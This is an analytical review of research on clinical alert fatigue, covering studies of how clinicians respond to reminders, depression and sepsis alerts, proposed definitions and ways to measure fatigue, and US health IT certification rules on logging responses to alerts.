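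The company says its monitor flags sepsis before clinicians suspect it. If the monitor now alerts earlier than the version that waited for organ dysfunction, clinicians will find fewer signs at the bedside to confirm an alert. They might dismiss more alerts for patients who later become septic, and more of those dismissals could be reasonable at the time.

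## Exposure to other alerts: primary care in New York and Los Angeles

Suppose a doctor is less likely to respond to a depression alert when she has just cleared 20 vaccination reminders than when she has cleared only two. Clearing those reminders gives her no information about whether her next patient is depressed. If the depression alert has not changed and the patients are comparable, the alert's relevance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the main possible explanation is the other alerts.

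In the hospital video study by Bonafide and colleagues, the earlier alarms came from the same child as the timed alarm, so they could be a good reason to doubt it. Alerts about other patients and other problems give no such reason. Two primary care studies, one in New York and one in Los Angeles, counted alerts of this kind. Neither study involved predictive alerts; the reminders were about present conditions, such as an overdue vaccine or a high questionnaire score.

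### Measuring overload and desensitization

Ancker and colleagues studied the Institute for Family Health, a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 clinicians there (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. Reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a chart. The clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders it offered.

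The researchers devised their own measures to test whether cognitive overload lowered acceptance of alerts, because no validated ones existed. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They could not read a million alerts to see which were uninformative, so they counted alerts repeated for the same patient in the same year.

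To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked monthly acceptance of reminders that the network introduced during the study, looking for an early peak followed by a decline.

The table shows the overload results for reminders. Each ratio compares clinicians' acceptance rates while holding the other measures constant. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30 percent lower, for example 14 percent instead of 20.

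| Measure | Change | Ratio of acceptance rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 100 more | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) |
| Reminders per visit | 1 more | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| Drug alerts per visit | 1 more | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) |
| Patients' other illnesses | 1 more on average | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 5 points higher | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) |

The amount of work made no detectable difference, but visits per year are a poor measure of time pressure. A part-time doctor who sees 30 patients every Monday has fewer visits a year than a full-time colleague who sees 15 patients a day, yet she has less time for each alert.

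### Why acceptance fell as reminders increased

The 30 percent drop for each extra reminder is close to what would happen if clinicians accepted a fixed number of reminders per visit. For example, if they accept 20 percent of reminders when they get three per visit and 14 percent when they get four, they accept 0.60 reminders per visit in the first case and 0.56 in the second. This could happen because clinicians are overloaded and run out of time or attention, or because the extra reminders were not worth accepting.

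*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* gives an extreme example from the redesign of a single alert. After the redesign, the alert fired 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clicks on its link fell from about 60 to 14 percent of firings, although staff still clicked the link 0.67 times per patient, the same rate as before.

Repeats need a separate explanation, because clinicians may be right to ignore them. When clinicians in New York had overridden a reminder once, they overrode later ones for the same patient 87.9 percent of the time. However, these overrides explain only part of the association between repeats and lower acceptance. If clinicians accepted 12.1 percent of all repeats, they would have to accept about 22 percent of first-time reminders to reach the typical overall rate of 19.4 percent. A 5-point rise in the share of repeats would then lower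 the overall rate by half a percentage point, a relative fall of 2.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Clinicians who received many repeats seem to have been less responsive in general.

Fatigue could be the reason, but overrides can also create repeats. Suppose two doctors each have a patient who needs a vaccine and visits three times in a year. The first doctor orders the vaccine at the first visit, so she gets one reminder and accepts it. The second waits until the third visit. If the reminder fires each time, she gets three and accepts one, an acceptance rate of 33 percent, and her delay caused the two repeats. Reminders that a doctor puts off also reappear alongside new ones, which raises her number of reminders per visit.

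The results for drug alerts don't fit the overload explanation well. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, and those who received more reminders per visit accepted more drug alerts (ratio 1.49, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 2.17). If other alerts used up clinicians' attention, both ratios should be below 1. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the first association may reflect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines. That is plausible, but if unmeasured differences between patients can nearly double acceptance, they could also have produced some of the 30 percent drop.

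### Drug alerts that almost nobody accepted

Fatigue was hard to detect from responses to drug alerts because clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of them. A clinician who received the typical 966 alerts a year and accepted 0.3 percent of them would accept about three. If fatigue lowered her acceptance rate by 30 percent, she would accept about two, and a difference of one alert a year could easily be chance. At least half of the clinicians had acceptance rates that rounded to zero, so their rates could hardly fall.

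This is a floor effect, which makes estimates imprecise as well as small. Each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated alerts was associated with a 16 percent drop in the acceptance of drug alerts. That drop is larger than the one for reminders, but the confidence interval ran from a 32 percent drop to a 3 percent rise.

Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the lack of an association does not show they were free of fatigue. The network had used the same record system since 2003, so some clinicians could have stopped reading drug alerts years before the study began. They could also have read the alerts and found almost none of them useful. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and physicians 0.2 percent, so the alerts alone do not explain the low rate. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to drug alerts more because they have less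 training in pharmacology.

Some predictive alerts would have the same problem. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic acknowledged 5 of 148 sepsis icons, so researchers could not have learned much there by comparing busy weeks with quiet ones.

### New reminders and a fading recruitment alert

Only six new reminders in New York had enough data for the desensitization test. Each had been in use for at least six months, and at least ten clinicians had received it five or more times. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for one of the six, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

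Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support desensitization, but the test was weak. A typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,200 reminders a year and could have become desensitized to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. The two that rose and then declined are also consistent with clinicians learning to use the reminder and later tiring of it.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) did find a decline in response rates. The alert prompted 178 physicians to consider referring patients to a clinical trial. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that physicians responded to about 50 percent of alerts at first and 35 percent in the 36th week, and that the rate fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks before levelling off. Ancker and colleagues describe the 2.7 percent as a weekly fall, but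 that would have brought the rate to near 19 percent by the 36th week, instead of 35 percent.

The physicians had not seen the alert very often, even though their behavior looks like desensitization. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives a total of 907 alerts, or about five per physician in 36 weeks.

The referral rate also fell faster than the response rate, from about 33 percent to 9 percent. If both rates are shares of the alerts that physicians received, about two-thirds of responses led to a referral at the start and a quarter did at the end. Physicians still answered many alerts but increasingly decided against a referral. They may have referred their most suitable patients early, leaving less relevant alerts for later. The study had no group of physicians who received their first alert in week 30, so it cannot show whether the decline came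 from fatigue or from less suitable patients.

### One depression alert in Los Angeles

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied one depression alert at UCLA Health, a large academic health system. Many of its clinics gave patients a standard depression questionnaire before the doctor came in. Any score above 4, which suggests at least mild depression, triggered an alert in the doctor's window without interrupting her. She could add a diagnosis, open a guideline, or record that she had started treatment or made a referral. She could also record that the patient had declined help or was already in treatment. The researchers counted a click on any of these options as a response.

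The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021. For each visit, the researchers counted the non-drug alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days (recent exposure) and the other non-drug alerts that appeared during the same visit (competing alerts). The count of competing alerts is closer to a test of overload, because those alerts compete for the physician's attention at that moment.

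Recent exposure included the depression alert itself, but that alert made up very little of it. The median physician saw the depression alert 72 times during the study, or about five times every 90 days. Physicians in the highest quarter of exposure had seen more than 720 alerts in 90 days.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, in which *p* is the probability of a response:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = physician's baseline + recent exposure + competing alerts + adjustments

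The baseline can differ between physicians, since some may be more responsive than others regardless of their exposure. The analysis adjusts for the physician's sex, specialty and graduation decade, and for whether the physician was the patient's regular doctor. It also adjusts for the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, questionnaire score, antidepressant prescriptions and any earlier diagnosis of depression.

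| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Estimated probability of a response | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% | 1 (reference) |
| 125–333 | 42.0% | 1.12 (1.04–1.21) |
| 334–720 | 31.5% | 0.71 (0.66–0.77) |
| More than 720 | 19.8% | 0.38 (0.35–0.42) |

An odds ratio of 0.38 means that the odds of a physician responding fell by 62 percent, from 0.65 to 0.25. The probability of responding fell less, by about half.

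Murad and colleagues also considered whether responses might fall because physicians who see many alerts know the condition better and need less guidance. They thought fatigue was a better explanation because responses rose slightly in the second-lowest quarter before dropping sharply. But physicians in the lowest quarter may have been less familiar with the alerts, so the small rise is not strong evidence for either explanation. An earlier study by Ancker's group found that acceptance was slightly lower with greater exposure across many types of alert, but it found no sign of fatigue for a depression alert.

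Competing alerts had a smaller effect. The estimated probability of a response was 35.2 percent with no competing alerts, 30.8 percent with one and 29.7 percent with three or more. The effect depended on recent exposure. Compared with none, three or more competing alerts reduced the odds of a response by 30 percent among physicians in the second quarter of recent exposure and by 44 percent among those in the third. The difference was not statistically significant in the lowest and highest quarters.

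Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with few recent alerts had attention to spare, while those with the most already responded so rarely that their rates could hardly fall further. The average response rate of 20 percent left room for a decline, but individual physicians can have much lower rates. A quarter of the physicians responded to 7 percent or fewer of their depression alerts over the whole study, so a competing alert could not have lowered their rates much.

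### A gradual decline after June 2019

The average number of competing alerts doubled in June 2019, from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit. Until then, physicians had responded at a fairly steady 50 to 60 percent of visits each month. The rate then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before two events that might otherwise explain it, a major upgrade of the record system in November 2019 and California's COVID-19 shutdown in March 2020.

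If overload within the visit fully explained the decline, the rate should have dropped almost at once, because the extra alerts were there from the first day. A gradual decline fits cumulative exposure better, at least at first. But if the number of alerts had doubled once and then stayed level, each physician's 90-day count would have stopped rising by September. A decline that continued after that would have to come from further increases in alerts, a slower kind of fatigue, or some other cause.

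The study had no comparison group of clinics without extra alerts, so the timing shows only that the decline followed the increase in alerts. Enthusiasm for the depression programme could have faded over the same months for unrelated reasons.

### Other explanations for the Los Angeles result

Physicians who receive many alerts may have sicker patients, work longer hours or dislike the record system more than those who receive few. Murad and colleagues partly addressed such differences by repeating the analysis with physician fixed effects, which compare each physician's visits with one another instead of with colleagues' visits. The odds ratios for both counts did not change significantly, so lasting differences between physicians are unlikely to explain them.

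The adjustments did not include the date of the visit, so differences over time remain a problem. A physician's exposure tended to be low before June 2019 and high after it, so comparing her with herself largely means comparing earlier visits with later ones. The upgrade and the pandemic did not start the decline, but both could have deepened it, and the model's estimate of the effect of alert exposure would then include some of their effect. Comparing physicians with different exposure in the same month would help separate the effect of exposure from changes over time.

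The 90-day count also mixes the number of alerts per visit with the number of visits. A physician who sees twice as many patients will see about twice as many alerts, even if each visit is no different, and she may respond less because she is short of time. The New York study found no effect of yearly visits, but that measure was too rough to rule out time pressure.

The response rate measures whether physicians clicked an option in the alert, not whether they treated depression. Psychiatrists had an estimated response rate of 7.8 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for specialists in internal medicine, but they presumably treated their patients' depression without using the alert. The results therefore show that physicians who received many alerts used the alert less, but not that their patients got worse care.

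Some evidence suggests that physicians took the patient's condition into account. The odds of a response rose by about 5 percent with each extra point on the questionnaire, or about 61 percent for ten points. They were 27 percent lower if the patient's record already listed depression, in which case the alert added less information. A next step would be to see how exposure changed these patterns. If busy physicians stopped answering alerts about mild symptoms but still answered those about severe ones, they were setting priorities. Fatigue would be more likely if responses fell as much for severe cases.

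### When hospitals remove alerts

Hospitals can also test the effect of exposure by removing alerts and watching how staff respond to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. They treat this as support for the overload explanation, but the rate could have fallen without any change in behaviour. Before the change, pharmacists overrode 93 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 percent.

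*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month at one hospital did not significantly change prescribing. Of the physicians surveyed, 55 percent admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. Stable prescribing suggests that the hospital lost little by removing the alerts, but it does not show whether physicians began to read the others more carefully. A fair test would compare responses to the same remaining alerts before and after the removal.

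### Testing exposure with a sepsis alert

The same approach could work for a sepsis or deterioration alert, but comparable patients would be harder to find. In Los Angeles, every alert reported a score on the same questionnaire, whereas a sepsis alert can fire before the illness or well after treatment has begun. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the alert came after sepsis had occurred in half of the 2,253 visits with both sepsis and an alert. If busy shifts produce more late alerts as well as more alerts overall, clinicians who see more alerts would respond less often because fewer of those alerts need a response. Reviewers would therefore have to decide which alerts were needed, without knowing how many others the clinician had seen.

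Tuttle and colleagues noted that a later sepsis alert may be more relevant than the first, so researchers could not treat repeat alerts as uninformative either.

Researchers should measure exposure separately for each clinician and count everything that interrupts them, including drug alerts and bedside alarms. The TREWS study did neither. A 90-day count could miss the effect of one overwhelming night, so a test of overload would need counts from the same hour or shift as the alert being studied. Researchers would also have to record the date and how many patients the clinician had, and keep the alert's threshold and design unchanged.

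A randomised design would remove more of the doubt. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour would change as they used the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi propose extending the stepped-wedge design, so that some clinicians always see the recommendations, some get only silent ones, and others start or stop seeing them at staggered times. The trial can then estimate two effects at any point:

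immediate effect = outcome with first exposure − outcome with no exposure

habituation effect = outcome with continuous exposure − outcome with first exposure

Suppose that in the sixth month, clinicians who never see a sepsis alert treat 50 percent of their sepsis patients within three hours. Clinicians seeing the alert for the first time treat 70 percent within that window, and those who have seen it all along treat 60 percent. The immediate effect is 20 percentage points, and the habituation effect is −10. Because all three groups work in the same month, a new record system or a winter surge cannot explain the differences.

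Wang and Baiocchi tested the design on simulated data, not on a sepsis alert. In their simulation of fatigue, each decision is either right or wrong, which would be misleading for an alert that is usually false. If 20 of 100 alerts are needed and a clinician acts on half of the 100 at random, she is right 50 times. If she tires and acts on only a quarter, she is right 65 times but misses 15 needed alerts instead of 10. A hospital should therefore look for habituation only among needed alerts.

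Their design varies exposure to one alert. To test the effect of other alerts, a hospital could switch off low-value reminders on randomly chosen wards and leave the sepsis alert as it is. If staff on those wards then missed fewer needed sepsis alerts, the lighter alert load would be the likely reason. The hospital should randomise wards instead of individual nurses, because nurses share patients and discuss which alerts to trust.

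Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between responding to 70 and 80 percent of needed alerts, researchers would have to record about 290 needed alerts in each group. At COMPOSER's rate of about 20 alerts per nurse per year, with a fifth of them needed, they would have to follow nearly 150 nurses across both groups for a year. They would need more nurses if wards differed widely in how they respond.

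## A proposed definition: the 2026 review of alert fatigue measures

A hospital has to decide what counts as alert fatigue before it can test whether a lighter alert load reduces it. Ray and colleagues looked for an agreed definition in systematic reviews, which normally have to define their subject. They found 22 reviews that reported at least one alert-related measure, but only one had an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present.

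The exception was *Technologic Distractions (Part 1)* (Kane-Gill, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to reduce alert fatigue, mainly in intensive care. It used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

### What the 22 reviews measured

| Measure | Reviews reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 12 |
| Override rate | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 10 |
| Positive predictive value or appropriateness of alerts | 7 |
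| Appropriateness of overrides | 3 |
| Response time | 2 |

All three reviews that covered the appropriateness of overrides were about medication alerts. Going by their titles, six of the 22 were about sepsis alerts, deterioration alerts or predictive models. Three of these six reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts, but none reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Even these counts may be too high, because Ray and colleagues credited a review with a measure if its authors had planned to collect it, even if they found no study that reported it. They also did not check how much the reviews overlapped, so one study could count in several of them. They acknowledge that they may have missed meta-analyses, had to judge what counted as an alert measure, and did not record which kinds of decision support each review covered. They rated 18 of the 22 reviews as medium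 quality and only one as high.

A review of reviews also leaves out definitions that appear only in individual studies, such as the explicit tests for overload and desensitization that Ancker and colleagues used in 2017. Still, there is probably no agreed measure, since O'Sullivan and colleagues also called for a standard definition after reviewing studies of drug interaction alerts.

### The Kane-Gill and Ray definitions

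Kane-Gill and colleagues proposed that future studies use a two-part measure of alert fatigue instead of the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues report that the proposal defines alert fatigue as the rate of inappropriate overrides per alert, accompanied by high cognitive load or desensitization. Researchers could measure cognitive load with existing workload scales.

Ray and colleagues instead propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained decrease in the appropriate response rate from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on engagement. They call their propositions hypothetical and say researchers still need to test them.

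The two rates can be written with the same symbols as the earlier examples, where *a* is the share of alerts that are needed, and *h* and *f* are the shares of needed and unneeded alerts that the clinician acts on:

inappropriate overrides per alert = *a*(1 − *h*)

appropriate response rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

The second formula assumes that the rate covers all alerts, so overriding an unneeded alert counts as an appropriate response. Ray and colleagues do not specify the denominator. If researchers calculated the rate for needed alerts alone, it would equal *h*.

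Ray and colleagues describe the Kane-Gill proposal as inappropriate overrides per alert in their results section, but as declining appropriate response rates in their discussion. These measures differ because acting on an unneeded alert is also an inappropriate response. A clinician who stops acting on unneeded alerts improves her appropriate response rate without reducing her inappropriate overrides.

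The two definitions also treat the causes of fatigue differently. Kane-Gill and colleagues make overload or desensitization part of the definition, so researchers who adopt it cannot test whether fatigue occurs without either. Ray and colleagues leave the causes out and suggest validating the measure by checking whether clinicians with more alerts, overload or distrust show larger declines.

Requiring evidence of a cause could exclude some of the worst cases of alert fatigue, because clinicians who stop reading their alerts may report a lighter workload. These clinicians could still qualify as desensitized, but Ray and colleagues don't name a tool for measuring desensitization, and other researchers have inferred it from falling responses to alerts.

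### Testing the definitions on the half-unread example

In the earlier example, a clinician received 1,000 alerts, of which 100 were needed, and then began leaving half of all alerts unread. Her *h* fell from 0.90 to 0.45 and her *f* from 0.05 to 0.025.

| Measure | Reads every alert | Reads half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appropriate response rate | 94.5% | 92.25% |
| Inappropriate overrides per alert | 1% | 5.5% |
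| Missed share | 10% | 55% |

The number of alerts does not change, so it is no help here. She now misses more than half of the patients who need her, but the appropriate response rate falls by only 2.25 percentage points. Missing 45 more needed alerts lowers the rate by 4.5 points, while acting on about 22 fewer unneeded ones raises it by 2.25 points.

Inappropriate overrides per alert rise more than fivefold, so the change shows up much more clearly in the first part of the Kane-Gill measure. Whether she would meet the second part depends on how the researchers measure overload and desensitization.

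When few alerts are relevant, the overall rate of appropriate responses can be high even if doctors mishandle all the relevant ones. In the Seoul chart review, 92.4 percent of responses were appropriate, although doctors failed to respond properly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The rate would have been 96.3 percent if they had handled all 28 properly and 89.0 percent if they had handled none properly, a difference of just over seven percentage points.

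When a clinician leaves a random half of her alerts unread, her appropriate response rate falls only if most of the alerts she had been acting on were needed. If 5 percent of alerts in the example had been needed, instead of 10, her rate would have risen slightly, from 94.75 to 94.88 percent.

The TREWS counts come close to this point, because clinicians confirmed almost as many alerts for patients without sepsis as for patients with it. If later sepsis is used as a proxy for need, and confirmation is counted as the response, 75.0 percent of responses were appropriate. If clinicians had confirmed half as many alerts of each kind, the figure would have been 74.8 percent, but the share of alerts for patients with sepsis that they did not confirm would have doubled, from 33 to 66 percent.

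The Kane-Gill rate has a different weakness because it depends on the share of alerts that are needed. Suppose the hospital had lowered the alert threshold while the clinician was losing interest, and the share of needed alerts had dropped from 10 to 2 percent. Her inappropriate overrides would have risen only from 1 to 1.1 percent of all alerts, even though she would still have missed 55 percent of the needed ones.

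Hospitals should therefore report needed alerts separately, giving both the missed share and the number of needed alerts used to calculate it. They should also report how often clinicians act on unneeded alerts. A clinician could reduce her missed share to zero by acting on every alert, which would expose many patients to tests and drugs they don't need.

### Choosing a baseline

Ray and colleagues define fatigue as a decline, so the result depends on when measurement starts. If staff miss 55 percent of needed alerts during the baseline period and still miss 55 percent a year later, they do not count as fatigued under this definition. This could easily happen with a new sepsis alert on a ward where staff have been dismissing other pop-ups for years.

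A hospital can also measure its baseline too early. In the New York study, acceptance of two new reminders rose for six months, possibly because clinicians were still learning to use them, and then declined. If responses are low in the first month because clinicians are still learning, a baseline from that month may make a later decline look like no change. Ray and colleagues also warn that other demands on clinicians may be unusually high during the baseline period or vary with the season.

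Their definition does not specify how large the fall must be or how long it must last. Statistical significance does not determine how large a fall should count, because a large hospital can detect a trivial fall and a small hospital can miss a serious one. Ray and colleagues suggest that the size of the decline could measure the extent of fatigue. That fits better with the interviews by Newton and colleagues, who concluded that fatigue lies on a continuum rather than being simply present or absent.

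Researchers can reasonably control for staffing levels and the severity of patients' illness, but if they adjust for the number of alerts each clinician has seen, they may remove the effect they are looking for.

### Changes in staff, patients and models

Staff turnover can hide fatigue that affects everyone on a ward. Nurses might miss 10 percent of needed alerts in their first year and 40 percent in their second, then leave. If half the nurses are always in their first year and alerts are evenly shared, the ward will miss 25 percent every year, even though each nurse gets worse. To detect this decline, the hospital would have to follow individual nurses from their first alert. It should also compare those who leave with those who stay, since the most fatigued may leave first.

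A change in the mix of patients can create the opposite error. Suppose that of 100 needed alerts, 60 concern obvious cases and 40 concern subtle ones, and that clinicians miss 5 percent of the obvious cases and 30 percent of the subtle ones. They miss 15 percent overall. If staff then learn to treat all the obvious cases before the alert fires, only the 40 subtle cases still count as needed, and the missed share doubles to 30 percent. Yet clinicians respond to each kind of case as before, and the number of missed alerts has fallen from 15 to 12.

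This is a reason to report the number of missed alerts as well as the share. Reviewers could also grade how obvious each case was when the alert fired, then compare responses only within each grade.

The appropriate response rate can also fall when the share of needed alerts changes, even if the clinician behaves the same way. A clinician who acts on 70 percent of needed alerts and 5 percent of unneeded ones has a rate of 92.5 percent if a tenth of her alerts are needed, and 90 percent if a fifth are. This fall is larger than the one in the half-unread example.

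When a vendor updates a model, the number of alerts and the patients they concern may change suddenly. A hospital could keep the old version running silently for a few months and compare staff responses using only the alerts that both versions would have fired. The comparison would still be imperfect, because staff may trust those alerts more or less after seeing the others change.

### How many alerts reviewers would have to read

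The choice of measure greatly affects how many alerts a study needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the half-unread example, reviewers would need about 1,900 alerts from each period with the appropriate response rate, or about 240 with inappropriate overrides per alert. With the missed share, fewer than 20 needed alerts from each period would be enough, and reviewers could expect to find that many among 200 alerts.

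That example involves a very large loss of attention. A hospital would presumably want to notice a problem sooner, such as when the missed share rises from 10 to 20 percent. The approximate number of needed alerts for each period is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two missed shares, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of finding one that doesn't exist. With shares of 0.10 and 0.20, *n* is about 196.

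If 2 percent of alerts are needed, reviewers would have to read 9,800 alerts from each period to find 196 needed ones. A hospital with 1,000 alerts a month would need almost ten months for the baseline and another ten for the comparison, by which time its staff and software may have changed. Showing that the decline was sustained would take longer. The calculation assumes that alerts are independent, so the hospital could need more of them if a few clinicians account for many of the alerts.

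Software could reduce the reading by removing alerts for patients whose treatment had clearly begun. If it removed 80 percent of the 9,800 alerts and none of the needed ones, reviewers would have 1,960 charts to read, 196 of them for needed alerts. They would still have to check a sample of the removed alerts. Finding no needed alerts in a sample of 300 would suggest that the true share was below about 1 percent, but 1 percent of the 7,840 removed alerts is 78, which is large compared with 196 needed alerts.

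Small errors by reviewers matter as much. If reviewers recognise all 196 needed alerts but also label 1 percent of the unneeded ones as needed, they add 96 alerts to the needed group. A clinician who acts on 5 percent of unneeded alerts will have correctly overridden about 91 of these. Those overrides would be counted as misses, raising her apparent missed share from 10 to 38 percent. A second reviewer should therefore check every alert that the first labels as needed, preferably without seeing the first verdict.

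### What a hospital would have to record

To calculate a missed share and investigate why it changed, a hospital would need to combine several records that it usually keeps separately.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every alert the model computed, including muted and silent ones, with the score, threshold and model version | Separates changes in the software from changes in behaviour |
| When each alert appeared, on whose screen and for how long | Shows who had a chance to respond |
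| Every click, stated reason and closing of the chart without an answer | Distinguishes dismissal from no recorded response |
| Orders, drugs given, vital signs and notes before and after the alert | Helps reviewers decide whether the team had already acted |
| The clinician's role, shift, number of patients and date of first exposure to the alert | Allows comparisons of the same clinician over time |
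| All other alerts and alarms that the clinician received | Measures the suspected cause of fatigue |
| Each reviewer's separate verdict on the alert and the response | Shows how reliable the missed share is |

Existing logs could supply most of these records, but not the reviewers' verdicts. A hospital without the resources to review charts continuously could review a random sample every few months, using the same written criteria each time. It should mix charts from different periods and hide their dates, in case reviewers become stricter or more lenient over time.

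Clinicians may behave differently if they think the hospital will use the records to discipline them. A nurse who fears a reprimand for missed alerts has a reason to acknowledge every one. Replacing names with codes would let researchers follow the same nurse over time without telling her manager who she is.

### The US certification rule

Federal rules in the United States already require health record systems to be able to log some responses to alerts, but not responses to predictive alerts. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Medicare can reduce payments to hospitals that don't use certified software.

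ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, requires certified software to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support. The software must be able to export that feedback with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement does not oblige hospitals to collect or analyse the data.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the evidence-based category excludes predictive tools, which the rule defines as tools whose models learn relationships from training or example data. The feedback requirement therefore covers a drug interaction pop-up but not a machine-learning sepsis alert such as COMPOSER or TREWS. A sepsis alert that follows fixed rules could fall under it, even if it interrupts the same nurse about the same patient.

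In December 2025, ONC proposed to cut the rules on decision support. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers would no longer have to disclose details of their predictive tools, such as the training data and the external validation process, or follow certain risk management practices for those tools.

ONC published the final version, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, effective December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the disclosure and risk management requirements but keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based decision support. As under HTI-1, the feedback requirement does not cover predictive alerts.

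The validation information in the disclosures could have helped a hospital judge whether a model's results were likely to apply to its own patients, and so how many necessary alerts to expect. The disclosures would not have shown how clinicians responded to alerts. ONC removed the requirement partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the government could propose a further rule, HTI-6, before the end of 2026. For now, a hospital that buys a predictive alert cannot rely on certification to guarantee a log of clinicians' responses. Its contract would have to require the vendor to supply one, along with the muted alerts and the model version behind each score.
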